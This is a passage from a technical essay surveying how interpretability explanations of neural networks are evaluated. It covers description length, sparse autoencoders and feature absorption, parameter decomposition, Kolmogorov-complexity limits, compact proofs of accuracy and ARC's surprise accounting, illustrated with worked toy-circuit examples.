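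They then compared language models on the task of choosing the right name. Earlier studies had found one circuit in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them, although two of the Pythia models scored unexpectedly high against GPT-2 models. If the method is reliable, a researcher could study Pythia-160M and apply the interpretation to a model with 2.8 billion parameters, where finding circuits takes much more computation.

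A third experiment compared tasks instead of models. GPT-2's activations when predicting the next word had a congruity of 0.48 with its activations when identifying parts of speech. Congruity was clearly higher for predicting full stops and closing brackets, which depend heavily on grammar, but not for articles or prepositions.

The method can be used without knowing what the shared algorithm is, but it needs a circuit for each model to decide which components the variants may alter. GPT-2 has more than one circuit for choosing names, and using a different one would give different variants and perhaps a different score. The method also measures similarity with linear functions, so two networks that run the same algorithm but store its variables in non-linearly related ways could count as different.

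## Explanations as short descriptions

Penalising complexity can rule out a contrived explanation, but we then have to decide how much accuracy to give up for a simpler one. One way to decide is to measure both complexity and errors in bits. According to the minimum description length principle, the best explanation of some data is the one that lets us send the data in the fewest bits.

### Two-part codes

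A sender who uses a two-part code first states an explanation and then corrects its errors, so that the receiver can recover the data exactly. The description length is

bits to state the explanation + bits to correct its errors

The correctness test and the complexity measure therefore merge into one number. (Surprise accounting, a way of scoring estimates of a model's behaviour, also adds two quantities in bits.)

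The original door is too small for its formula to be shorter than its truth table. The table has eight outputs, which take 8 bits. If each input's name takes 2 bits and each choice between AND and OR takes 1 bit, the formula a AND (b OR c) also needs 8 bits.

Suppose a larger door requires a card and at least one of 19 other credentials:

F = a AND (x₁ OR x₂ OR … OR x₁₉)

Its truth table has 2²⁰ rows, so it costs 1,048,576 bits. Five bits are enough to name any of the 20 inputs, so the formula costs 20 × 5 bits for names and 19 × 1 bit for connectives, or 119 bits. (The formula needs no brackets if both people agree to group everything to the right. A few more bits would mark where it ends.)

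An even shorter description uses the rule "the door opens whenever there is a card", which takes 5 bits, and names the one row where that rule is wrong, which takes 20 bits. In that row, the visitor has a card and nothing else.

| What the sender states | Bits for the statement | Bits for corrections | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| the whole table | 1,048,576 | 0 | 1,048,576 |
| the door never opens | 5 | 10,485,740 | 10,485,745 |
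| a | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| a AND (x₁ OR … OR x₁₉) | 119 | 0 | 119 |

After the correction, the 25-bit description is exact. It amounts to "a card opens the door unless the visitor has nothing else", which is a good explanation for a visitor.

Description length measures how much regularity in the data an explanation captures. If the data are only a truth table, it doesn't measure whether the network computes its output the way the explanation describes. Sufficient reasons have the same limitation. To test this, the data must include the network's internals, such as its activations or weights.

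Description length also doesn't measure whether a person can follow the explanation. A short program can generate random-looking numbers that nobody can predict by reading the program. Worked examples make an explanation longer but often help people understand it.

### Paying per input feature

The sender can send fewer bits if the receiver tolerates some error. Claude Shannon's rate-distortion theory describes this trade-off, and in 2019 Macdonald and colleagues used it to define which input features are relevant to a neural network's output. The sender transmits the values of some features, and the receiver fills in the others at random and runs the network. The distortion is the average squared difference from the original output, and the rate is the number of features sent.

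For the original door at (1,1,1), sending nothing gives a distortion of 5/8, sending the card gives 1/4, and sending the card and the code gives 0. With a yes-or-no output, this is again the probabilistic version of a sufficient reason, since a distortion of 1/4 means the output stays the same with probability 3/4. To avoid searching through every set, Macdonald and colleagues gave each feature a score between 0 and 1 and minimised the distortion plus a constant times the sum of the scores.

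The rate here counts features rather than bits, so a pixel that the receiver could have guessed from its neighbours adds as much to the rate as a surprising one. Someone also still has to choose the constant.

### Sparse autoencoders

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat a sparse autoencoder, with its large dictionary of learned features, as a way of sending a network's activations to a friend. The sender transmits the dictionary once and then, for each token (a word or part of a word), lists the active features and their strengths. The list costs at most about

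L₀ × (B + log₂ D) bits

where L₀ is the number of active features, B is the number of bits for each strength, and D is the size of the dictionary. They apply the formula to GPT-2 with B = 7.

| Method of sending GPT-2's activations | L₀ | Dictionary size | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| all 768 activations directly | 768 | none | 5,376 |
| a typical sparse autoencoder | 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 |
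| one feature for every possible text of 128 tokens | 1 | 50,257¹²⁸ | 2,006 |

The paper gives 13,993 bits for the last method, but that figure comes from multiplying the two terms in the brackets instead of adding them. The autoencoder still comes first, although the comparison favours it because it is the only one of the three that loses information (it accounts for 93% of the variance in the activations).

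The table also leaves out the bits needed to describe the dictionary. At 7 bits per number, the autoencoder's dictionary takes 25,000 × 768 × 7 bits, or about 134 million. The autoencoder saves 3,971 bits per token compared with sending the activations directly, so it takes about 34,000 tokens to make up for the dictionary. The last method's dictionary would have about 10⁶⁰¹ entries, and its savings could never make up for that. A full two-part code, which includes the dictionary, therefore penalises memorisation much more heavily than a count of bits per token does.

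Ayonrinde and colleagues add a requirement they call independent additivity to make the explanations readable. A person must be able to understand each feature separately, and the explanation of several features together must be the sum of their separate explanations. This rules out ordinary file compression, in which the meaning of one part depends on the rest. The requirement seems sensible, because 25,000 features form more than 300 million pairs that could interact.

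The researchers tested the approach on handwritten digits by training autoencoders of different sizes with the same reconstruction error. Small dictionaries learned fragments of digits, and very large ones learned features that looked like whole digits from the training data. The dictionary with the shortest description length was between these in size and learned pen strokes. This is encouraging because people think of digits as made of strokes, but the test used only one simple dataset and the researchers judged the features by eye.

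### Features with unexplained gaps

Most sparse autoencoders are trained with a penalty on the number of active features, or a similar quantity, rather than on bits, because sparsity is easier to optimise. The sparsest dictionary isn't always the one that needs the fewest bits. Suppose features A and B are each present in 10% of inputs, independently of each other. An autoencoder can learn A and B, or it can learn "A only", "B only" and "both". The second dictionary is sparser, with 0.19 active features per input instead of 0.20, but it takes 0.954 bits per input to specify which features are active, compared with 0.938 for the first. If A and B usually occurred together, the second dictionary would be better by both measures.

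Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found that sparsity can also keep a feature from activating on some of the inputs it should detect. They studied autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. One learned feature appears to detect words that start with S, but it doesn't activate on "short". Another feature, which responds to "short" in various spellings, activates instead and also encodes that the word starts with S.

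Interventions confirmed that the "short" feature had absorbed part of the more general "starts with S" feature. A linear probe gave the direction that represents "starts with S". Deleting the "short" feature greatly reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter, but deleting it had no significant effect if the probe's direction was removed from it first.

Absorption happens because using one feature is sparser than using two. In a toy experiment with four known features, an autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently. When a specific feature occurred only alongside a general one, the autoencoder learned to switch off the general feature whenever the specific one was present. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds published by others. It was more common in wider and sparser autoencoders.

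The gaps make it risky to use such a feature as a detector. Someone who looked only at the examples that activate a "deception" feature most strongly might not notice that the feature doesn't activate on certain kinds of deception.

Counting bits may not solve this problem either. Ayonrinde and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which every bird is an animal. We can apply their formulas using the frequencies from the toy experiment, where 25% of inputs contain an animal and 5% contain a bird.

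| Dictionary and code | Active features per input | Bits per input |
|---|---|---|
| "animal" and "bird", sent separately | 0.30 | 1.098 |
| "animal but not a bird" and "bird", sent separately | 0.25 | 1.008 |
| "animal", then "bird" only if there is an animal | 0.30 | 0.992 |

The second row shows absorption, which scores better on both measures if the sender transmits each feature separately. The intact "animal" feature scores better only if the code uses the hierarchy, and then by less than 2%. So replacing sparsity with description length helps only if researchers also choose a code that suits the structure of the data.

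### Splitting the weights into parts

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) looks for a short description of the weights a network uses on each input, because the weights determine what the network does, while activations show what it represents. The paper writes the network's full list of weights as a sum of parameter components, which are lists of the same length. In a good decomposition, the components are faithful (they add up to the original weights), minimal (few are used on any one input) and simple (each involves as little machinery as possible).

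Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), trains the components with three loss terms, one for each property.

- The faithfulness loss is the mean squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the components.
- For the minimality loss, the method estimates from gradients how much each component matters on an input. It keeps the top k and measures how far their output is from the network's.
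- The simplicity loss penalises active components whose matrices have high rank, which roughly means that they respond to many independent directions in the activations.

Each component is as large as the whole network, which makes APD expensive, and researchers have to guess k. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, remove both problems. Their method (SPD) breaks each weight matrix into matrices of rank one, the simplest kind, which researchers can later group into larger components. It also trains a small network to predict each part's causal importance g on each input, from 0 to 1. A part with importance g should be safe to scale by any number between g and 1 without changing the output. The total loss is

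faithfulness + β₁ × (output error after random scaling) + β₂ × (the same, one layer at a time) + β₃ × (the sum of gᵖ over all parts)

where p is a positive constant. The last term pushes importances down, and the middle terms push them up again for parts the network needs.

A successor from 2026 is adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, use on a small language model. VPD has five loss terms. Two are the error after random scaling and the sum of importances, as before. A third is the error after adversarial scaling, in which an optimiser looks for the scaling of the supposedly unimportant parts that does the most damage. This prevents two parts that cancel each other from both counting as unimportant just because removing them together is harmless. A fourth term penalises any difference between the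 original weights and the sum of the parts. The fifth penalises parts that are important on many inputs. If we count each part as either important or not, a part that is important on n inputs in a batch adds an amount proportional to

n × log₂(1 + n)

We can calculate this last term for the original door network, where h has a weight of 1 from b and another from c. Weights matter only on inputs where the door opens, because scaling them down can never open a closed door. If we treat the two weights as one part, that part is important on three inputs and the term equals 3 × log₂ 4 = 6. If we treat them as two parts, the weight from b is important at (1,1,0), the weight from c is important at (1,0,1), and either one is enough at (1,1,1). The term then equals 2 × log₂ 3 + 1 × log₂ 2, or about 4.2. The penalty is therefore lower for two separate routes to opening the door than for one unit that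 computes b OR c. At (1,1,1) the penalty is the same for either route, so the decomposition isn't identifiable there.

### Results on toy models and a language model

The first tests used toy models whose mechanisms the researchers believed they knew. In one, the network compresses 5 inputs into 2 internal numbers, or 40 into 10, and should have one mechanism per input. SPD found parts that pointed in the right directions to three decimal places and were almost the right size. APD's parts were about 10% too small.

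Another toy model uses 50 neurons to compute 100 simple functions. Both methods split the weights leading into the neurons into 100 parts, one for each function. APD also split the weights leading out of the neurons into 100 parts, while SPD found a single component of rank 50. In the 2025 SPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues attribute the difference to a bad choice of k in APD. They may be right, but they say they were originally unsure which answer was correct, so this part of the test had no known answer. SPD's result also depends on β₃. When they set it too high, SPD also split the outgoing weights into roughly one part per function.

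The 2026 study is a much harder test, on a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. VPD split the model's 24 main weight matrices into parts, about 10,000 of which were ever used. On average, 205 of these were important at each position in a text. Many seemed to have a recognisable job, and the researchers used them to edit by hand how the model predicts emotions. These edits are better evidence than a plausible label because they changed the model in a predictable way.

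The description is much shorter than the original matrices for a single prediction, but it may be no shorter for the whole model. The original matrices contain about 28 million numbers. Each part consists of between 1,536 and 3,840 numbers, so the 205 parts in use at one position take less than a million, while 10,000 parts take between about 15 and 38 million.

The parts also don't fully reproduce the model. Its cross-entropy loss, a measure of prediction error, was 2.71 originally, 2.84 after random scaling, and 2.94 when only the important parts remained. The model had reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training. The adversarial test, which searched for a harmful scaling, was more damaging. The divergence from the original predictions, where 0 means identical, was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40 after 320 steps, when the predictions no longer resembled the original ones.

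This decomposition fails the strict definition, which requires that any scaling of the unimportant parts be harmless. Bushnaq and colleagues report this failure and argue that complete robustness isn't necessarily desirable. If they are right, someone has to choose how hard the adversary may search, and the result depends heavily on that choice.

Transcoders replace a layer with a simpler function that has few active features. VPD reproduced the model better than transcoders for a given number of active parts when each method used its usual training objective. This advantage disappeared when all the methods used the same objective, although VPD performed better than the others when test conditions differed from training conditions.

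### Shortest descriptions depend on the language

A more general theory allows any computer program as an explanation. The Kolmogorov complexity of a function, K(f), is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) uses this measure to derive limits on what explanations can achieve.

K(f) depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant. We can run a program written in one language in another by adding a translator, so the two lengths differ by at most the length of the translator. Rao points out that this difference becomes negligible for sufficiently complex functions.

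But it isn't negligible for explanations short enough to read. The code for the larger door has 32 five-bit words and uses 20 of them as names. Suppose the two people agree that one spare word means "at least one of the other inputs". The formula then becomes "a AND at-least-one-other", which takes 5 + 1 + 5 = 11 bits instead of 119. It is now shorter than the rule with a correction, which takes 25 bits. Comparing description lengths therefore means little unless researchers fix the language before they see the candidate explanations.

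### Nobody can compute the shortest description

No program can calculate K(f) for every function f. If one could, a second program could use it to check functions one by one until it found the first with no description under a million bits, and then compute that function. The second program would itself be a description of that function much shorter than a million bits, which is a contradiction.

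We can therefore show that an explanation is short, but usually not that it is the shortest. Any working description gives an upper bound on K(f). If researchers fail to find a short explanation of a network, there may be none, or they may not have thought of it. Restricting the language helps a little. A computer could try all of the roughly 67 million strings of up to 25 bits in the code for the door, but there are more than 10³⁶ strings of up to 119 bits, which is too many to try.

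### What simpler explanations must get wrong

Under Rao's complexity gap theorem, an explanation significantly simpler than a model must differ from it on at least one input. If the two agreed on every input, they would be the same function and so have the same Kolmogorov complexity.

The theorem is less of a problem for explainable AI than it sounds. "Simpler" here means shorter than the model's shortest exact description, not just shorter than its weight file or truth table. The larger door has a table of more than a million bits and an exact explanation of 11 bits. The theorem also doesn't determine how often a simpler explanation is wrong. "The door opens whenever there is a card" is wrong in one of 1,048,576 rows, and if nobody ever arrives with only a card, it is never wrong in practice. Rao's claim that every explanation with fewer bits than K(f) has an average error above zero therefore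 fails when some inputs never occur.

The theory gives a stronger result for functions with no pattern. Rao considers a random truth table with n inputs and claims that any explanation at least about n bits shorter than the table will almost certainly be wrong on at least a quarter of the rows. This claim is too strong, because an explanation that copies 90% of the table and answers 0 for the remaining rows would be wrong on only about 5% of all rows. The proof does work for explanations up to about 18% of the length of the table. For 20 inputs, that is about 189,000 bits, so a random function has no explanation that anyone could read, even if we accept errors on nearly a quarter of the rows.

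Rao also considers smooth functions of continuous inputs, whose outputs can't change faster than some fixed rate. One way to describe such a function is to divide the input space into small cells and list one output for each. If each input runs from 0 to 1 and the output changes no faster than the input, describing the function to within 0.1 takes 64 cells for two inputs and about 10²⁷ for twenty. Rao concludes that models with many inputs are particularly hard to explain. That is true of the worst functions, but not of every function with many inputs. The average of a thousand inputs is also smooth, and "take the average" describes it exactly.

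Rao applies these limits to regulation and argues that no rules can allow unrestricted AI capabilities while demanding negligible error and explanations that people can understand. This is correct if "unrestricted" includes models as patternless as a random table. But it doesn't excuse a lender who claims that a particular model is too complex to explain accurately. The model may have a short description that nobody has found yet, and since K can't be computed in general, the model's size doesn't show whether one exists.

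## Explanations as proofs and as heuristic estimates

A short description of a network is not evidence that the network fits it. Suppose an engineer claims that a network follows the rule for the larger door, which needs a card and at least one of 19 other credentials. We could run the network on all 1,048,576 combinations. But if one unit takes a weighted sum of the 19 credentials and outputs 1 when the sum exceeds 0.5, we can instead check that each of its 19 weights is above 0.5. Any one credential then switches the unit on, and further credentials can't switch it off. A few more comparisons cover the card and the output unit. A couple of dozen comparisons therefore prove what would otherwise take a million runs, but choosing them requires knowing what the unit does.

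*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) uses this kind of saving to measure how good an explanation is. The target is a model's accuracy, and a candidate explanation is a proof that the accuracy is at least some number b. Each proof consists of a program that computes b from the model's weights and an argument that, for any weights, the program never returns more than the true accuracy. The argument is short compared with the list of weights, so the length of the proof is roughly the number of steps the program takes.

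Two proofs require no understanding of the model. The trivial proof shows that the accuracy is at least 0% and takes no steps. The brute-force proof runs the model on every input, which gives the exact accuracy but takes a very long time. An explanation is good by this standard if it leads to a proof that is much shorter than brute force and still gives a bound close to the true accuracy. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe the method as a way to evaluate explanations that researchers have found by other means.

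### A network that finds the largest number

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers, each between 0 and 63. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

Each model has one attention head, which gives every number some attention and mostly copies the numbers it attends to. On average, increasing a number by one multiplies its attention by about 3.4, so a number ten higher than another gets more than 200,000 times as much. The largest number therefore usually dominates the output. The order of the numbers and a path that bypasses the head have almost no effect.

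The researchers turned this explanation into 102 proof strategies. One of them, the cubic proof, relies on the head taking a weighted average. The model is right on the input (50, 10, 20, 30) if it is right on simpler inputs such as (50, 10, 10, 30) and (50, 20, 20, 30), which keep the largest and last numbers and contain at most one other value. The program needs to check only these simpler inputs, whose number is on the order of 64³ instead of 64⁴.

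Sub-cubic proofs save more work by treating all the much smaller numbers alike, since they get so little attention. The program assumes that the head copies whichever of them would do the most harm. It also finds the worst case for different parts of the model separately, which can be far too pessimistic. For example, suppose that on some inputs one part contributes 0 to the right answer and another contributes 10, and on all other inputs these amounts are swapped. The total is always 10, but adding the separate minimums gives 0. The researchers reduce this problem with the "mean+diff trick", which moves the average of one part into the other before taking the minimums.

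| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
| cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| sub-cubic, without the mean+diff trick | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2¹³ |
| sub-cubic, with a simpler description of attention | 2²² | 67.5% | 2¹² |

The last column counts the free parameters still needed to describe the model's behaviour fully, if the structure used in the proof is right. The cubic proof is the most impressive, because it takes about four million times fewer operations than brute force and loses less than five percentage points. The pattern is weaker below that, since the last proof leaves the least unexplained but takes more operations than the two above it. The researchers call the link between understanding and proof length suggestive, which seems right.

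They also found that a more faithful explanation gives a tighter bound for a proof of the same length. Some sub-cubic proofs assume that attention depends only on the size of the number receiving it. This is nearly true of all the models, and the bounds tended to be tighter for the models where it was closer to true.

### Why short proofs give loose bounds

A proof has to allow for the worst values that the unexplained parts of a model could take, rather than replacing them with zeros or averages. Gross and colleagues call this a pessimal ablation. Small errors can then add up to a large one. The head's attention scores come from multiplying several matrices, and a simple approximation to the product has only a small error. But when the researchers approximated each matrix separately and allowed for the worst way the errors could combine, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude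 larger than the real error, which made the resulting guarantee worthless.

They could avoid this by multiplying the matrices out, but a short proof is meant to save that work. They suspect that there is often no short reason why random errors fail to build up from layer to layer. If so, the problem will probably get worse in deeper networks.

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, tried the method on a network that adds two numbers, a and b, and gives the remainder after dividing by 59. Earlier researchers had established what its main layer of 512 neurons does by running it on every input, but not how the layer does it. Yip and colleagues found that the layer approximates an integral. For each of a few frequencies k, the neurons together estimate

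∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] × cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c))

where φ runs from −π to π, c is a possible answer, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. Each neuron contributes the area of one thin rectangle under the curve. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct answer.

This explanation makes it possible to bound the error without running the network on every pair of numbers. For the four frequencies in the main network, the proven bounds on the relative error were between 48% and 70%, while the real errors were between 3% and 5%. Any bound below 100% shows that the explanation contains some information, but these bounds are more than ten times too large, even for a network with a single layer. The proof assumes that the curve is as steep as possible everywhere, and the researchers don't know an efficient way to account for errors that cancel out.

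### Settling a disagreement with a proof

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues used proofs to examine the two conflicting analyses of networks that multiply elements of a group. They trained 100 networks to combine two reorderings of five objects. Five objects have 120 reorderings, so each network has 14,400 possible inputs.

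Chughtai and colleagues had argued that such networks represent reorderings as matrices and multiply them. Stander and colleagues had argued that each neuron sorts the reorderings into groups and responds the same way to every member of a group. Wu and colleagues found a structure that accounts for both observations, in which the neurons track how a reordering moves a small set of points. An idealised network built this way treats every pair of inputs alike, so a single run is enough to check it.

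The proof then works as follows.

1. Use the explanation to build the idealised network.
2. Calculate how far its score for the correct answer exceeds its score for any wrong answer.
3. For each input, bound how far the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count the inputs for which the lead from step 2 exceeds the difference from step 3.

The real network must be right on all the inputs counted in step 4. A false explanation can't produce a false guarantee, because the idealised network would differ too much from the real one for many inputs to pass.

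The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.2 seconds for brute force. It guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks. The researchers inspected the weights and identified 45 networks that didn't fit their explanation, and the average bounds imply that all of these got a bound of 0%. All 100 networks had the properties reported in the two earlier analyses, so the failed proofs, rather than those properties, revealed the gap in the explanation.

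The proof based on the idea that neurons sort reorderings into groups gave a bound of 0% for every network. Wu and colleagues don't take this as a refutation, because someone has to turn an informal explanation into a program, and a better translation might have given a better bound. They also knew their own explanation best, so the comparison probably favours it. A bound of 0% is therefore only weak evidence against an explanation, although a tight bound is strong evidence for one. Interventions had the opposite weakness in this case. When Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that could not fit the explanation, the results still appeared to support it.

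### Assuming that unexplained parts are unrelated

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research organisation, funded the work of Gross and colleagues but doesn't expect proofs to work for large networks. According to ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, this is because a proof has to allow for every way the parts of a network might interact, including ways that have nothing to do with the behaviour being explained.

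Suppose training leaves the door's unit h with tiny weights from 1,000 irrelevant sensors, half of them +0.002 and half −0.002. If all the sensors with positive weights are on and the rest are off, they add 1 to the total, which is enough to switch h on without a code or a fingerprint. A worst-case proof has to account for this. But if the sensors go on and off independently, their contributions nearly cancel, and their sum has a standard deviation of about 0.03, so it would almost never reach the threshold of 0.5. Because we assumed independence, a standard inequality would turn this reasoning into a proof. In a real network, the irrelevant inputs come from earlier layers, and we would have to prove that no hidden pattern connects them.

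Mathematicians have the same difficulty with much simpler objects. Nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are 0s, though that is the obvious estimate for anyone who knows of no pattern in them.

ARC therefore proposes to assume by default that a model has no structure beyond what somebody has pointed out so far. A heuristic explanation is a best guess about the model's behaviour under that assumption, and anyone can overturn it by pointing out more structure. ARC argues that researchers already reason like this when they study circuits. If one neuron detects curves and has a strong connection to another, they conclude that the second neuron also responds to curves, without first proving that no third neuron cancels the effect.

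Gabriel Wu, a visitor to ARC, drafted a heuristic explanation for the network that finds the largest number. It roughly follows the cubic proof but estimates the error terms instead of bounding them. The resulting estimates of the network's accuracy are much closer to the true value than the proven bounds are. This is encouraging, although we would expect a best guess to be closer than a guaranteed minimum.

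### The presumption of independence

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, state the default assumption behind these estimates. If we have estimates for P(A) and P(B) but know nothing about how A and B are related, we should estimate

P(A and B) ≈ P(A) × P(B)

and revise the estimate if we later notice a connection. For two quantities X and Y, the equivalent rule is to estimate the average of XY as the average of X times the average of Y.

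One of their examples is the number of twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If we treat "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" as independent, we expect about N/(ln N)² pairs. We can then correct this estimate. For instance, if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. All the known corrections together raise the estimate by about 30%. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many twin primes, but this argument is a good reason to expect it.

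The same reasoning predicts infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 1, until somebody notices that one number in every such pair is even, so the only pair is 2 and 3. Christiano and colleagues conclude that even an estimate of 100% can be wrong, because the probabilities measure only the uncertainty due to chance, not the possibility that we have missed something.

We can apply the rule to the door by assuming that each credential is present half the time. The probability of b OR c is 1 − ½ × ½ = ¾, and combining this with the card gives ½ × ¾ = ⅜, which is exactly right. If the network instead computes (a AND b) OR (a AND c), each AND is 1 with probability ¼, so the rule gives 1 − ¾ × ¾ = 7/16. This is too high because the rule treats the two ANDs as independent when both depend on the card. Once somebody points this out, we can estimate the cases with and without a card separately,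 which gives ¾ and 0, and average them to get ⅜.

Christiano and colleagues want a general procedure for such revisions. They define a heuristic estimator as a program that takes a quantity and a set of arguments about it, and returns a best guess. They list properties it should have. For example, its estimate for a sum should be the sum of its estimates, it should accept any proof, and repeating or reordering the arguments should make no difference. In 2022 they knew of no estimator with all the listed properties. Their best attempt, which tracks selected correlations between parts of a circuit, sometimes returns probabilities below 0 or above 1.

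*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds the requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If we could use the estimator to work out that its estimate was too low, it should have returned a higher one.

### Why an estimate can be an explanation

We could also estimate how often a circuit outputs 1 by running it on random inputs. If it outputs 1 on all of a thousand inputs, that is stronger evidence than a heuristic argument, which might leave out an important fact about the circuit. Christiano and colleagues still don't count sampling as an explanation, because it doesn't show why the circuit outputs 1. If somebody scrambled the circuit to hide how it works, sampling would give the same result, but to prove that the circuit always outputs 1, we would have to find the hidden structure.

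Christiano and colleagues call sampling inductive, because it infers a general tendency from individual outputs, and heuristic arguments deductive, because they work forwards from the structure of the circuit. ARC now calls the result of a heuristic argument a mechanistic estimate. Christiano and colleagues admit that they can't define the distinction between inductive and deductive formally. Removing the randomness from sampling wouldn't make it deductive, since we could choose the sample with a fixed formula and learn no more about the circuit.

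A proof can also explain very little. Checking every input one by one proves that a circuit always outputs 1, but it doesn't explain why every check succeeded. Christiano and colleagues suggested subtracting something like an argument's length from its score to account for the coincidences it contains, but they didn't know how to measure those coincidences properly.

### Surprise accounting

ARC later proposed a way to measure them. If an event has probability p, its surprise is log₂(1/p) bits, so a coin landing heads has a surprise of 1 bit. The score of an explanation is

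total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

and lower is better. The surprise of the explanation counts the facts in it that could easily have been otherwise. As in a two-part code, both quantities are in bits.

ARC's worked example is a circuit with eight inputs. The inputs feed into a top half and a bottom half, each made of seven AND or OR gates arranged in a tree, with NOT gates on some of the connections. A final gate combines the two halves. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 2⁸ = 256 inputs. This fact is the target of the explanation.

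| What we have noticed | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| the final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Without an explanation, each of the 256 outputs is equally likely to be TRUE or FALSE, so each has a surprise of 1 bit, for a total of 256 bits.

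Next, we notice that the final gate is an OR, which takes 1 bit to specify because it could have been an AND. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE ¾ of the time, so the surprise for each of the 256 outputs falls to log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits. This explanation more than halves the total, although it is far from a proof.

We then compare the NOT gates in the top and bottom halves. In the first layer, exactly one connection in each corresponding pair has a NOT gate. In all the later layers, either both connections have one or neither does. There are 15 pairs, and the two connections in each could have been the same or different, so noticing the whole pattern takes 15 bits.

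This pattern makes the two halves tend to disagree. In the first layer, matching connections always carry opposite values, a correlation of −1. If one gate is an AND and its partner is an OR, their outputs remain opposite, but if both are the same kind of gate, the correlation disappears on average. We haven't yet looked at which gates are ANDs and which are ORs, so we assume that half of the pairs match. Each layer of gates then halves the correlation, which is −⅛ after three layers. The chance that both inputs to the final gate are FALSE is therefore ¼ × ⅞, or about 0.219, instead of 0.25. The final OR gate outputs TRUE about 78% of the time. The remaining surprise falls by just over 15 bits, but describing the pattern takes almost that many.

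Finally, we notice that wherever the top half has an AND, the bottom half has an OR, and vice versa. This takes 7 bits for the seven pairs of gates. Matching connections therefore always carry opposite values in every layer, so the bottom half computes the negation of the top half. Anything OR its own negation is TRUE, so no surprise remains. The pattern of NOT gates saved almost nothing by itself, but this final step depends on it.

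To decide whether to look for a better explanation, ARC compares the total surprise with the amount of optimisation that produced the behaviour. ARC built the circuit by choosing the gates in the top half at random, copying them to the bottom half in negated form, and joining the halves with an OR. Compared with a random circuit of the same shape, this construction fixed seven gates and 14 NOT positions in the bottom half, the type of the final gate, and whether its two inputs match. These add up to 23 binary choices, which equals the total surprise, so there is no reason to expect a better explanation unless another pattern arose by chance.

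The best explanation doesn't have to be a proof. For a circuit that computes a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input thoroughly, ARC expects that we could do no better than treat the output as random. ARC also accepts a lookup table as the explanation of memorised facts if no explanation based on general patterns has lower total surprise.

### Testing the idea on very small networks

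ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in 2026, is a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. ARC considers a network fully understood if somebody can estimate its accuracy from its structure with no more total surprise than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network. By this standard, ARC more or less fully understands networks with up to 32 parameters.

It has focused most on networks that read a sequence of numbers one at a time and have to find the position of the second largest.

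| Parameters | Length of sequence | Accuracy | ARC's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | all but about 1 in 13,000 | fully understood, with about 40 bits |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | more or less fully understood |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | not understood |

For two numbers, x₀ and x₁, the second largest is the smaller. The smallest network gives each position a score and picks the position with the higher score. ARC shows that the difference between the scores has the form a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where the coefficients a₀ and a₁ are positive and take different values in six regions of the plane. In four regions, the coefficients differ in the direction that guarantees the right answer. In the other two, they are equal to within about one part in 2¹¹, so the network makes a mistake only when x₀ and x₁ are almost the same. The predicted error rate is about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate.

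The 40 bits come from the following checks.

- The signs of all ten weights, and whether each of the four weights between hidden units is larger or smaller than 1, cost 14 bits.
- Which coefficient is larger in each of four regions costs 4 bits.
- The near-equality of the coefficients in the other two regions costs 11 bits each, or 22 bits.

Steps that would work for any weights add no bits of surprise. For example, ARC first rescales the hidden units, which never changes the network's behaviour. Almost no surprise remains after the explanation, because its calculation of the error rate is nearly exact. ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly matches the amount of optimisation done in training, since training probably had to make the coefficients in those two regions almost equal.

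This method checks the regions one by one, which isn't practical for longer sequences because the number of regions grows exponentially with sequence length. For the network with 32 parameters, ARC reduced the work by using approximate symmetries between regions, but it is less sure that this counts as a full understanding.

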